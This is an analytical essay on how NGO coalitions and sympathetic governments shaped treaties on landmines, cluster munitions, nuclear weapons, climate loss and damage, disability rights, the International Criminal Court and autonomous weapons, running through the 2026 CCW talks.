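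Even opponents of the ban accept the first part of his argument. The military historian Mike Croll, who doubted that a ban would do any good, credited humanitarian groups and the media with bringing mines to public attention. The second part is harder to establish, because other things had changed too. Rutherford quotes a Canadian diplomat who thought the arms control agenda was empty at the time, so negotiators had little to distract them. Williams also considers the end of the Cold War an important condition.

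The political scientist Maxwell Cameron, whom Collins quotes, sees "little evidence" that NGO pressure produced Axworthy's invitation. The invitation surprised most campaigners as much as it did the diplomats. Yet it moved the talks to a new forum and gave them a deadline. Governments took other important steps too. Austria wrote the draft, and Britain announced its own ban within weeks of a change of government in May 1997. On this view, the campaign provided publicity for a treaty that a few sympathetic states produced.

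The evidence for the campaign's influence is better for the year before, when Canada still opposed a ban. Collins relies here on a study by Brian Tomlin. André Ouellet, Axworthy's predecessor, was receiving a lot of mail about mines, and he thought it futile to pay for clearing them while others laid new ones. He said publicly that in his "personal view" mines should be banned everywhere. Robert Lawson, a desk officer in his ministry, faxed the transcript to Mines Action Canada, whose supporters flooded the minister's office with congratulations on Canada's new policy.

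Canada did not have a new policy yet, but the UN Secretary-General had mistakenly listed it among the countries with a moratorium on exporting mines, and Ouellet pressed the defence minister to make the list correct. In January 1996 Canada announced a moratorium on the production, transfer and use of mines. By the standards of process tracing, this episode is fairly good evidence of influence. It also shows an official using the campaign to win an argument inside his own government.

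Without the campaign, Canada might well have had no policy for Axworthy to pursue boldly, and far fewer than 50 governments would have signed a declaration in Ottawa. The campaign could easily have spent several more years in the CCW without Axworthy. Williams similarly says that neither side could have done it alone.

It is less clear how much of the text the campaign changed. Cameron observes that the treaty met, point by point, the objectives of the campaign, the Red Cross and Mines Action Canada. But several core-group governments wanted the same text and could claim the same success. Collins's account also does not establish that the press release from Ottawa changed anyone's position in Oslo, where other delegations had their own reasons to refuse the Americans.

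### What two later treaties copied and changed

Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can injure people for years, as mines do. In November 2006 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) failed to agree on negotiating a ban. Norway invited willing governments to meet in Oslo three months later, and a coalition of NGOs worked alongside a core group of governments. In May 2008 a conference in Dublin adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, with 107 states taking part. Ninety-four states signed it that December, but the United States, Russia and China did not join.

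The organisers had followed the landmine example closely up to this point, but they made more concessions on the text. The 2008 convention exempts some weapons that contain fewer than ten submunitions and meet several technical conditions. It also allows members to take part in military operations with countries that have not joined. Several NATO governments wanted that provision so that they could sign and still fight alongside the United States. The United States had stayed out of the 1997 landmine treaty after the drafters refused the exceptions it wanted, but most of its allies joined the 2008 convention once their concerns were accommodated.

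The campaign for a nuclear ban went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can open negotiations even if the major powers object. In December 2016, 113 states voted to open negotiations and 35 voted against. On 7 July 2017, the negotiating conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, with one abstention. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part.

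The nuclear treaty had about as many supporters as the mine ban, but they had much less to give up. Many of the governments that signed the mine ban in 1997 owned mines and later destroyed them, whereas no government that voted for the nuclear treaty had nuclear weapons. Collins noted the difference in 1998, quoting the Canadian campaigner Douglas Roche, who said that landmines were almost peripheral to the security of major governments, while nuclear weapons were central to it. The same procedures can be used for any weapon, but they don't make a government willing to give up one it considers essential.

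### Did the ban affect countries that never joined?

China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States refused to sign in 1997, mostly because they wanted mines to defend borders. By November 2026, 35 states were still outside the treaty, according to *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, an AFP report on Boursorama. The campaign hoped to influence such countries through stigma, by making mines so disreputable that even governments with a legal right to use them would prefer not to.

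The United States is the best evidence that stigma can work. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that it used antipersonnel mines only once after the 1990s, in an isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002. It produced no new ones and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. It also paid for more mine clearance than any other country. Stigma can't explain all of this, because the American export moratorium dates from October 1992, the month the campaign began. But stigma may help explain why successive presidents kept the moratorium.

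American restraint was also easy to reverse. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the previous administration's limits and let commanders decide where to use mines that deactivate themselves. According to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*, the campaign's 2026 report cites visual evidence that American forces may have dropped antivehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. The treaty does not cover antivehicle mines, but the suspected system, Gator, was designed to scatter antipersonnel mines as well.

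Other non-members were never as restrained. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has used them every year since the campaign's researchers began publishing in 1999. Stigma seems to have worked best on a democracy that had a critical press, access to expensive alternatives to mines and, for most of the period, no enemy at its border.

The effects are much larger among members. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), a summary by one of the campaign's founders, reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines and that 157 of the 162 members say they hold no stockpile. Thirty-two members have cleared all their known minefields. Casualties have probably fallen too, although the comparison is rough. A common estimate in the late 1990s was 26,000 a year, and the campaign recorded 6,929 in 2025, including victims of other unexploded weapons.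 That was still the highest recorded number since 2020.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 27 December 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became the first countries to leave the treaty. Finland followed on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five cited the threat from Russia as their reason. In a joint statement in March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had asked for "flexibility and freedom of choice" in defending NATO's eastern border.

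Military commanders in Latvia, Estonia and Finland had not asked to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) quotes a Latvian military assessment of January 2024 that advised against leaving. The head of Estonia's armed forces told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was no need to leave at that time. Finland's forces wrote in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. The campaigners have an interest in quoting these officers, and officers can change their minds as a war goes on, but the statements suggest military necessity was not the only reason for the withdrawals. Ministers may also have wanted to reassure voters and show resolve to Russia.

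In the 1990s the campaign had succeeded by turning a military question into a humanitarian one. In 2025 the five governments made it a military question again, and defence ministers again led the discussion. The campaign still had its evidence, its law and its allies. At least 22 member states, the UN Secretary-General and 101 Nobel laureates objected, and over 80,000 Europeans signed a petition, but none of this stopped any of the five governments. The campaign called other members' public reaction "relatively muted", and at their December 2025 meeting the members as a group expressed only "regret".

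Ukraine is a harder case, because the treaty does not allow a member to withdraw during an armed conflict. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty until the war ends. The other members declared that the treaty does not permit suspension, and Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has since produced and used new mines. At Oslo, the United States had asked for a right to withdraw in a national emergency, which might have made Ukraine's actions lawful, but the conference refused. Ukraine is therefore breaking the treaty, but other members can say so, and the rule stays intact for everyone else. Campaigners would add that a ban that members could leave in an emergency would fail in the wars for which they wrote it.

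Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, more than a quarter of the number that all treaty members have destroyed since the 1990s, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

The campaign's director, Tamar Gabelnick, replies that the withdrawals are dangerous but "do not define the treaty". She points to Lebanon, which joined during a conflict. The Marshall Islands and Tonga had joined the year before, so the treaty has lost five members and gained three. Norway's example also supports her argument, since it too borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty and criticised the departures. But small Pacific states had little use for mines, and the countries that left are among the most likely to have to defend a land border. The treaty has kept nearly all its members, though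 few of them have had to choose between the ban and what they believed their defence required.

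## How have coalitions won clauses where they could not change the forum?

The landmine campaign could leave a blocked forum because its treaty was worth having even without the largest armies. Small island states had no such option on climate change, since a treaty among countries that emit very little would not slow sea-level rise. They had to get what they could from consensus talks that included the largest emitters. Campaigners for disabled people's rights and for an international criminal court also worked inside general UN negotiations, where they had to deal with whichever governments took part. All of these coalitions made concessions to get wording they wanted into a treaty.

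### The islands' insurance clause

In 1987 tidal waves flooded Malé, the capital of the Maldives. Two years later, island governments from the Pacific, the Indian Ocean, the Caribbean and the Mediterranean met there to plan a common strategy on sea-level rise, and in 1990 they founded the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS). Morgan, Carter and Manoa (2024), in *Leading from the Frontline*, argue that Pacific leaders had a "unique moral authority" because global warming threatened the existence of their atolls. The alliance had few other resources. It still has no fixed budget, permanent secretariat or formal charter, according to *Why small, climate-vulnerable island states punch well above their weight*.

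*Borrowing Power to Influence International Negotiations* (Betzold, 2010) argues that a party with little power of its own can "borrow" it from outside sources, and that AOSIS did so between 1990 and 1997, shaping the talks far more than one would expect from its members' own power. The islands could draw on climate science, the support of other developing countries and the skills of foreign lawyers. The argument is persuasive if one can show what a group borrowed and how the group used it. Otherwise, any success by a weak party could count as proof of borrowed power.

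The first chair of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), Robert Van Lierop, was an American civil rights lawyer whom newly independent Vanuatu had recruited to represent it at the UN. The Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development (FIELD), a public-interest group, advised AOSIS for free and represented it in the negotiations. Private donors helped pay for this work. In September 1991, for example, the John Merck Fund (1991) made a grant for FIELD to give small islands legal advice during the talks.

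That December, Vanuatu proposed an International Insurance Pool on behalf of AOSIS. Industrialised countries would pay into it to compensate small islands and low-lying coastal developing countries for "loss and damage" from sea-level rise. Toussaint (2023), in *Loss and Damage, Climate Victims, and International Climate Law*, reports that scholars credit the drafting largely to Michael Wilford, a maritime and insurance lawyer who consulted for FIELD. The design followed existing treaties on nuclear accidents and took some ideas from the rules on oil spills, so governments had already accepted similar schemes elsewhere.

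Under Wilford's text, the pool would cover the cost of abandoning land or adapting buildings and crops to floods, while a separate climate fund would pay for sea walls. The pool would pay nothing for ten years, and after that only if both the speed and the total amount of sea-level rise passed agreed figures. AOSIS expected that there might be no claims for several decades. This put off the expense, but industrialised countries would still have had to accept from the start that they owed compensation, and they resisted strongly.

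The proposal got into the consolidated drafts at two negotiating sessions, but governments left it out of the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Article 4.8 does list insurance among the measures that members must give "full consideration" to meet the needs of small islands and other vulnerable countries. *The role of the Alliance of Small Island States* (Ashe, Van Lierop and Cherian, 1999) calls the convention a "singular triumph" for the alliance. That description seems generous for the insurance clause, and Van Lierop had led the alliance.

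The phrase "loss and damage" outlasted the insurance pool. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has an article on loss and damage, but an accompanying decision excludes liability and compensation. In 2021, 134 developing countries proposed a facility to pay for loss and damage, without success. A year later they got the subject onto the conference agenda in Egypt, again on condition that it would "not involve liability or compensation". This time the conference agreed to set up a fund, but did not decide who would pay into it.

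It took the islands 31 years to get a fund, and they never got the duty to compensate that an insurance lawyer had carefully defined. AOSIS and FIELD deserve credit for agenda-setting, because the 1991 text contains both the phrase and the idea. They deserve less credit for the result in 2022, when far larger countries were asking for the same thing. Van Lierop told Gabbatiss (2023), in *The Carbon Brief Interview*, that parts of the idea came from his civil rights work and that there was no single moment of inspiration.

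### A draft protocol and a temperature limit

The 1992 convention did not require any country to cut its emissions by a fixed amount. In September 1994 Trinidad and Tobago submitted a draft protocol for AOSIS that would have required such cuts. Under the convention, governments must receive a proposed protocol at least six months before the session that is to adopt it. The secretariat's note on the draft, UNFCCC's *Matters Relating to Commitments* (1994), is dated 27 September, and the first conference of the convention's members opened in Berlin on 28 March 1995. The islands had therefore met the deadline by a day, so nobody could refuse to discuss their text on the grounds that it was late.

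According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental talks, the draft required industrialised countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2005 and placed no new duties on developing countries. AOSIS had taken the 20% from a well-known target that a 1988 conference in Toronto had proposed, so opponents could hardly claim the islands had made it up.

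The Berlin conference did not adopt the draft, but delegates agreed to negotiate a protocol. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that many journalists and NGOs had arrived believing the conference would fail without at least that agreement. The resulting Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set an overall cut of only about 5% for industrialised countries, by 2008–2012, though it kept the exemption for developing countries. That exemption had helped the islands keep their allies, but it also gave American opponents one of their main arguments, and in 2001 the United States refused to ratify.

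The alliance's best-known clause also began with a defeat. In 2010 governments meeting in Cancún adopted 2 °C as their limit for global warming, although the islands wanted 1.5 °C. But the governments also agreed to review the limit by 2015 and consider 1.5 °C then, which gave the islands a scheduled chance to ask for it again.

At the Paris conference in 2015, Fletcher, then a minister in St Lucia, worked to unite island delegations around the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". The Marshall Islands brought together a "High Ambition Coalition" of rich and poor countries, and the EU and the United States worked with it. Australia refused to support the 1.5 °C target. The islands had wanted a 1.5 °C limit but accepted a final text in which governments aim to hold warming "well below" 2 °C and to pursue "efforts" to limit it to 1.5 °C.

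That promise has had more effect than its wording suggests. The Paris conference also asked the UN's climate science panel for a report on 1.5 °C. The report, published in 2018, found that meeting the limit would require net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by about 2050. Morgan and colleagues record that by 2021 major powers had committed to net zero by mid-century, and they consider the Pacific islands' role in the Paris Agreement crucial. The treaty would probably not include 1.5 °C without the islands, because they asked for it when the large emitters had settled on 2 °C. It is harder to say how much of the later policy follows from the 1.5 °C limit.

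### Outsiders on the delegation

Small delegations need help because they can't attend every meeting. An outside adviser to Palau's team at the 2022 climate conference writes in Earth Law Center's *Small Island Developing States at International Climate Conferences* that island teams are often less than a quarter the size of most rich countries' teams. When several drafting groups meet at the same time, such a country may need an extra lawyer to have anyone in the room.

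Secondment gives a lawyer and the organisation that pays her access to meetings closed to observers. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Faculty, students and alums actively involved in Paris climate negotiations* describes how Erica Lyman, a professor at the school, advised the Maldives in Paris. The Maldives chaired AOSIS at the time, so she could help its legal team on loss and damage and on the treaty's final provisions. She also worked with a small group of lawyers who reviewed the agreement's wording.

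Some advisers stay in the field longer than most diplomats. Farhana Yamin, a lawyer from FIELD's climate programme, negotiated for AOSIS between 1996 and 2002 and was advising the Marshall Islands by the Paris conference. The London Conference's speaker profile, *Farhana Yamin*, credits her with a key role in building the High Ambition Coalition. Such profiles tend to overstate their subjects' achievements, but two decades of contacts among delegations would have helped her build it.

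The drawback is that the adviser works for the government. She follows its instructions even when her own organisation would prefer something stronger, and she can't publish what she hears. The adviser on Palau's team considered his greatest accomplishment there to be that a negotiator trusted him to put Palau's priorities first. A campaign that wants to criticise the same government therefore needs other people to do it. Governments can also end the arrangement whenever they like. Van Lierop says he was taken out of the climate talks in 1994 at "a very inopportune moment", when they were moving quickly.

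### Why the chair's text matters

A seconded lawyer can help one state make a proposal, but the chair decides what happens to dozens of proposals. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, explains why governments give chairs this power. With 150 states and many disputed points, there may be no proposal that a majority prefers to every alternative. States also hide what they would settle for, since revealing it invites others to offer no more. As a result, they can fail to agree even when there is a deal they would all accept.

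The usual solution is for states to tell the chair privately what they could accept, and for the chair to write a single negotiating text. Delegates then argue over changes to that text instead of comparing rival drafts. The chair also controls the timetable, the order of business and who speaks. In Tallberg's theory, a chair uses these advantages to help everyone reach a deal and, where several deals are possible, to steer them towards the one the chair prefers.

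The value of a friendly chair depends on the voting rule. Suppose 150 states, in five blocs of 30, are negotiating a treaty whose strictness runs from 0 to 10. Nobody thinks a treaty below 3 is worth signing. The strictest texts the blocs would accept are 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10, respectively. The chair prefers an 8.

- **By consensus**, every bloc has to accept the text, so it can't go above 4. A friendly chair gets a 4 where an unfriendly one might propose a 3.
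- **By a two-thirds vote**, 100 states are enough. The chair needs four of the five blocs and can propose a 6, which is three points better than the unfriendly chair's text.

The chair also has to know what each bloc will accept. A proposal of 7 would lose the second bloc and get only 90 votes. The private conversations therefore matter, and a coalition is useful to a chair if it can reliably say which terms each government would accept.

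Tallberg describes a rival theory in which chairs mostly try to be impartial, because everyone expects it of them and they lose their authority if they don't. In *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, a study of climate talks, Walker and Biedenkopf (2020) find that negotiators let a chair mediate when they trust the chair to be competent and to act in everyone's interest. If so, a coalition gains most from a chair who sympathises with it but whom its opponents also trust, and praising the chair too loudly could weaken that trust.

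### NGOs at the drafting table

In the negotiations on a disability convention, NGOs helped write the single draft text. On 27 June 2003, the UN committee in charge of the talks set up a working group to prepare it, with 27 seats for governments, 12 for NGOs and one for a representative of national human rights institutions. *UN Disability Convention*, by the National Council on Disability, an American federal agency, calls this unprecedented for an official UN drafting committee.

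The committee let the Disability Caucus, the joint body of the NGOs at the talks, fill those 12 seats. The caucus, later known as the International Disability Caucus, gave one to each of the seven members of the International Disability Alliance, a network of global disability organisations. The other five went to Europe, the Americas, Africa, West Asia, and Asia and the Pacific. Because the NGOs made the choice themselves, governments could not pick the most convenient campaigners, but hundreds of organisations had to accept someone else as their representative.

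The group met in New York from 5 to 16 January 2004. Luis Gallegos of Ecuador, who chaired the main committee, proposed Don MacKay of New Zealand as its coordinator. On the first morning, Gallegos spoke of the NGOs' responsibility to guide the process, according to Landmine Survivors Network's *UN Convention on the Rights of People with Disabilities* (2004). The network, which Rutherford had co-founded, published daily summaries of the discussion, so groups without a seat could follow the drafting. The group worked mainly from a draft by Gallegos that drew on contributions from governments and civil society.

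One clause it discussed covered "reasonable accommodation", which means changes that allow a disabled person to take part on equal terms, such as a ramp at a workplace or extra time in an exam. On 14 January MacKay asked Rehabilitation International, an NGO that would have been kept out of the room at most treaty talks, to report on a small meeting about the concept. Landmine Survivors Network noted wide agreement on the main elements and no objection to either the EU's or the chair's framing of them. The small group had discussed what the duty should achieve before choosing between the two texts.

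The working group adopted its whole draft by consensus on 16 January, and the main committee used it as the basis for negotiation. The final convention of 2006 requires states to take "all appropriate steps" to ensure reasonable accommodation, and a refusal to provide it counts as discrimination. But the duty does not cover accommodations that would impose a "disproportionate or undue burden". Employers and governments can use that exception, and an organisation drafting alone would probably have left it out.

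The NGOs clearly took part in writing the clause, but it is less clear that they changed it. American law and an EU directive of 2000 already contained the concept and a similar exception, so the clause might have looked much the same without the NGOs. They may have had more influence by explaining to other governments, many of which had no such law, what the duty would mean in practice.

Having seats did not let them settle disputes between governments either. *Resources Divide Delegates Drafting Disabled Rights Text* (Deselaers, 2004) reported that in the first week, developing countries wanted the treaty to provide for a transfer of resources, and rich countries resisted. The final article on international cooperation doesn't oblige anyone to pay a particular amount.

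After January the NGOs became observers again while governments negotiated. They had joined a consensus on the draft but still criticised it. The European Disability Forum, whose president had held one of the 12 seats, later published a position paper on the text. MacKay, who had spent two weeks drafting with the NGOs, went on to chair the main committee. In 2005 he issued a new chair's text, so he was again responsible for the document that everyone else amended.

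### A prosecutor for the international court

The Rome conference on an International Criminal Court was much larger. It opened on 15 June 1998 with 160 states, after six preparatory sessions in New York. During those sessions, a group of governments that wanted a strong court began to coordinate, with Canada as its first chair. Peace Magazine's *Negotiating for an International Criminal Court* lists Australia, Argentina, Costa Rica and most European countries, but not France, among these "like-minded" states. The group had about 60 members by the time of the conference.

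An NGO coalition had formed alongside this group. Its convenor was William Pace of the World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for stronger global institutions. Estimates of the number of NGOs in Rome range from 236 to more than 400, and their mandates and causes differed. They divided the work among 12 or 13 monitoring teams, as Marco Perduca of the NGO No Peace Without Justice explained in a Stanley Center radio programme. Because several meetings took place at once, such a coalition could follow the negotiations more closely than many small delegations could, and tell friendly governments what was happening in the other meetings.

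The dispute over the prosecutor shows what this cooperation achieved. In 1994 the UN's International Law Commission drafted a statute that let only states and the Security Council refer matters to the court. NGOs wanted a prosecutor who could open cases independently, because they feared that governments would rarely accuse each other and that the Council's permanent members would protect their allies. The United States and several other governments feared politically motivated prosecutions. Shortly before the Rome conference, Argentina and Germany proposed a compromise in which the prosecutor could open cases without a referral but would need permission from a panel of judges.

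On 10 July, a week before the Rome conference ended, Human Rights Watch published a count of the positions governments had taken in debate. *Rome Majority Favors Strong International Court* (1998) found large majorities for an independent prosecutor, for autonomy from the Security Council and for jurisdiction over atrocities in civil wars. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for all three, but delegates who had sat through the debate could check its figures. Hesitant governments could see from the count that they would not be alone in supporting these positions, and the chair could see that a strong text might pass by a vote.

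Philippe Kirsch, the Canadian diplomat who chaired the Rome Conference, and its other officers issued a series of papers with fewer and fewer options, then presented a complete statute as a package on the last day. India and the United States proposed amendments. Norway moved that the conference take no action on them, and large majorities agreed, partly because one successful amendment could have reopened everything else. The conference then adopted the statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. *Results of the Rome Conference for an International Criminal Court* (Scharf, 1998) lists the opponents as the United States, China, Iraq, Israel, Libya, Qatar and Yemen, although there is no official record of how each country voted.

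Article 15 of the Rome Statute lets the International Criminal Court's prosecutor open an investigation independently, subject to the judges' permission. Welch and Watkins, in *Extending Enforcement*, attribute the court's creation to the NGO coalition and the like-minded states together. Their influence on this clause is hard to separate, since Canada and most of Europe also wanted an independent prosecutor. The coalition probably mattered most for governments that had too few lawyers to form a view on every article.

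Pace later called the result "nearly universal". C-Fam, an advocacy group critical of the court, objected in *Aggressive Campaign Planned for Speedy Ratification of the International Criminal Court* that countries with 44% of the world's population had voted against the statute or abstained. The statute needed only 60 ratifications to enter into force, about the number of like-minded states, and the court came into being in 2002 without India, China or the United States.

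### What did the concessions buy?

Kirsch had votes to spare. Abstentions did not count, so 35 of the 120 supporters could have voted no instead and the statute would still have had its two-thirds majority. But some of those votes may have depended on the drafters' concessions, and a court without Britain and France would have had less money and authority, so the margin alone does not prove that the drafters conceded too much.

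France got a clause that let new members reject the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years, and it voted for the court's statute. The United States voted against it, even though the statute let the Security Council suspend a case for 12 months at a time, a weaker version of a power American negotiators had wanted. The island states had less choice in Paris because they needed the agreement of the large emitters, and the United States would not have accepted an article on loss and damage that exposed it to compensation claims. The United States joined the agreement without that exposure, although a later president withdrew from it.

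The biggest concession in Rome concerned which countries' membership would give the court jurisdiction. Many governments and NGOs wanted the court to have jurisdiction if any one of four states had joined: the one where the crime took place, the suspect's own, the victim's, or the one holding the suspect. The final statute kept only the first two. If a ruler commits atrocities against his own people in a country that has not joined, the court can't act, even if he travels to a member state, unless his own country accepts its jurisdiction or the Security Council refers the case.

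## What has the campaign against autonomous weapons won since 2012?

An autonomous weapon can select a target and attack it without anyone approving the strike. The person who activates it may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons, which were still largely hypothetical. The landmine campaign had relied on survivors and on figures from field hospitals, but fully autonomous weapons had no known victims yet.

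### Why did established groups take up a future weapon?

In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter argues that a few well-connected advocacy organisations act as gatekeepers for new causes. Smaller groups and donors look to them to learn which subjects are serious, so a cause they decline may fail, however many people the problem affects. The gatekeepers consider a cause's merits, but also who is proposing it, whether it fits their existing work and whether their usual partners would join.

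Autonomous weapons were a good campaign subject for Human Rights Watch. The organisation had helped to found the landmine campaign and had worked on the cluster munitions treaty, so it had staff and allies who knew how to run this kind of campaign. The subject looked like a poor choice at first because it sounded like science fiction, and a small group of academics who had been calling for limits since 2009 had received little response from the large disarmament organisations.

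Campaigners also had a precedent from 1995, when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in war. A defence ministry will give up a weapon more easily if it has not yet bought it. But campaigners who act early have to argue from predictions, and opponents can always reply that new rules are premature.

Other groups soon followed, and together they launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. By the end of 2021 it had more than 185 member organisations in 67 countries, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). Since 2009, the case against the weapons had changed much less than the standing of the people making it, which supports Carpenter's argument. The growing use of remotely piloted drones probably also helped the campaign.

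### From informal talks to a failed conference

The campaign got its subject onto a treaty agenda within months. In November 2013 CCW members told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the members' five-yearly review conference agreed to start a formal process. The campaign can't claim all the credit, because Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, had also called for a moratorium in 2013, and opponents gave up very little by agreeing to a discussion without a promised outcome.

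By the December 2021 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, 40 countries had called for new international law on autonomous weapons. But the convention works by consensus, and Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for preventing negotiations. The United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, which received little support. The conference agreed to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures over ten days in 2022, if there was enough money.

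The campaigners then argued for negotiating outside the CCW. Steve Goose, who directed Human Rights Watch's arms work, said countries needed "a different avenue". Jones assured governments in a statement on the campaign's website that public opinion and technical experts would support them outside the CCW. But no treaty process began outside it, and in 2023 CCW members gave their group of experts a somewhat better mandate. The group was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument" by the end of 2026, without prejudging whether that instrument would be binding.

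Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired this work. In the second session in 2024, he introduced a "rolling text" that combined the governments' proposals, and the group revised it until September 2026. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he told a preparatory meeting that the text had helped delegations move from political positions to legal, military and technical questions. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, so much of the bargaining happened in informal consultations.

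### Votes in the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has approved a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

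Governments' requests became more ambitious, while the majority voting for them stayed about the same size. In 2023 they asked the Secretary-General to collect their views. In 2024 they called for consultations in New York, open to the more than 60 UN members outside the CCW. Robert in den Bosch briefed these consultations and, in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, welcomed delegates who were new to the subject. The resolution of October 2026 called on CCW members to start negotiating an instrument.

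The supporters lost an important backer, the United States, which voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 but against in 2025 and 2026. In 2026 Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus also voted no, and China abstained.

Some of the 163 governments that voted in favour may not want to be bound by a treaty. The 2026 resolution referred to an "instrument", which could be voluntary, and a government can support negotiations while hoping to weaken the result. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) gives a more useful count. It lists 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, 70 of them CCW members. That is nearly twice the number in 2021 and 55% of the CCW's 128 members, but it would still be 16 short of two-thirds if every member voted.

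The resolutions also did not change the position of the governments blocking negotiations in Geneva. The annual meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), held there days after the First Committee's vote in November 2024, ended without notable progress, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024).

### How "meaningful human control" entered the official text

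Article 36, a British member of the campaign, began calling in 2013 for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase was useful because few governments would openly oppose it. It also shifted the discussion from how intelligent a machine was to what a person had to know and decide. The campaign adopted the phrase, and delegates were soon using it in the CCW talks.

The United States preferred the wording of a Pentagon directive of November 2012, which required "appropriate levels of human judgment". In 2025, Robert in den Bosch circulated a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. This term appears to combine the campaign's "control" with the Pentagon's "appropriate". At consultations early in 2026, one delegation treated it as interchangeable with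 the campaign's phrase, "meaningful human control", and wanted to prohibit any weapon that failed to meet the standard, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

In their final report of September 2026, the experts agreed that human control and judgement are necessary for complying with international law, but they removed the reference to ethics. The campaign had wanted more, as many of its members think it wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill someone, even if the attack is lawful. Russia insists that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control, which could make the requirement very weak in practice.

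The report does contain some specific measures, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the most detailed press account of the outcome. States should limit the kinds of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, the same four limits that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended in 2021. They should also be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible, and should guard against bias in data and operators' tendency to trust the machine too much. The experts wrote that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

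A second idea had less success. The ICRC and the campaign both proposed a treaty that would ban the worst autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ICRC considers the worst to be those whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people. Governments discussed this division for years, but the experts could not agree on what to prohibit. According to the ICRC, a ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but did not get into the final text.

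On Betsill and Corell's scale, the campaign has had moderate influence. It helped put autonomous weapons on the agenda and supplied terms that governments use to discuss them. There is no final treaty text that could show greater influence.

### What the experts agreed, and what they dropped

The experts finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that on the last day it was unclear whether they would agree on anything. They described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. The description excludes weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing.

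Human Rights Watch reported that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on late changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer covers all international law, only international humanitarian law, which applies in war. It does not mention the design and development of weapons. It also drops references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, although in den Bosch said that users must still be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects.

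Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but it welcomed the common ground and wanted to negotiate a treaty on that basis. Human Rights Watch took the same position, calling the report "significantly watered down" but a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Both probably had little choice but to accept the report despite its weakness, because a consensus document was their best evidence that the discussion phase was over.

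### Five days in Geneva

Before the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, governments had submitted different proposals for the experts' next mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a protocol (a treaty attached to the CCW) within a year. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked for the same timetable. The United States wanted a voluntary document, arguing that governments could apply it at once and update it as technology changed.

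| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Formal meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

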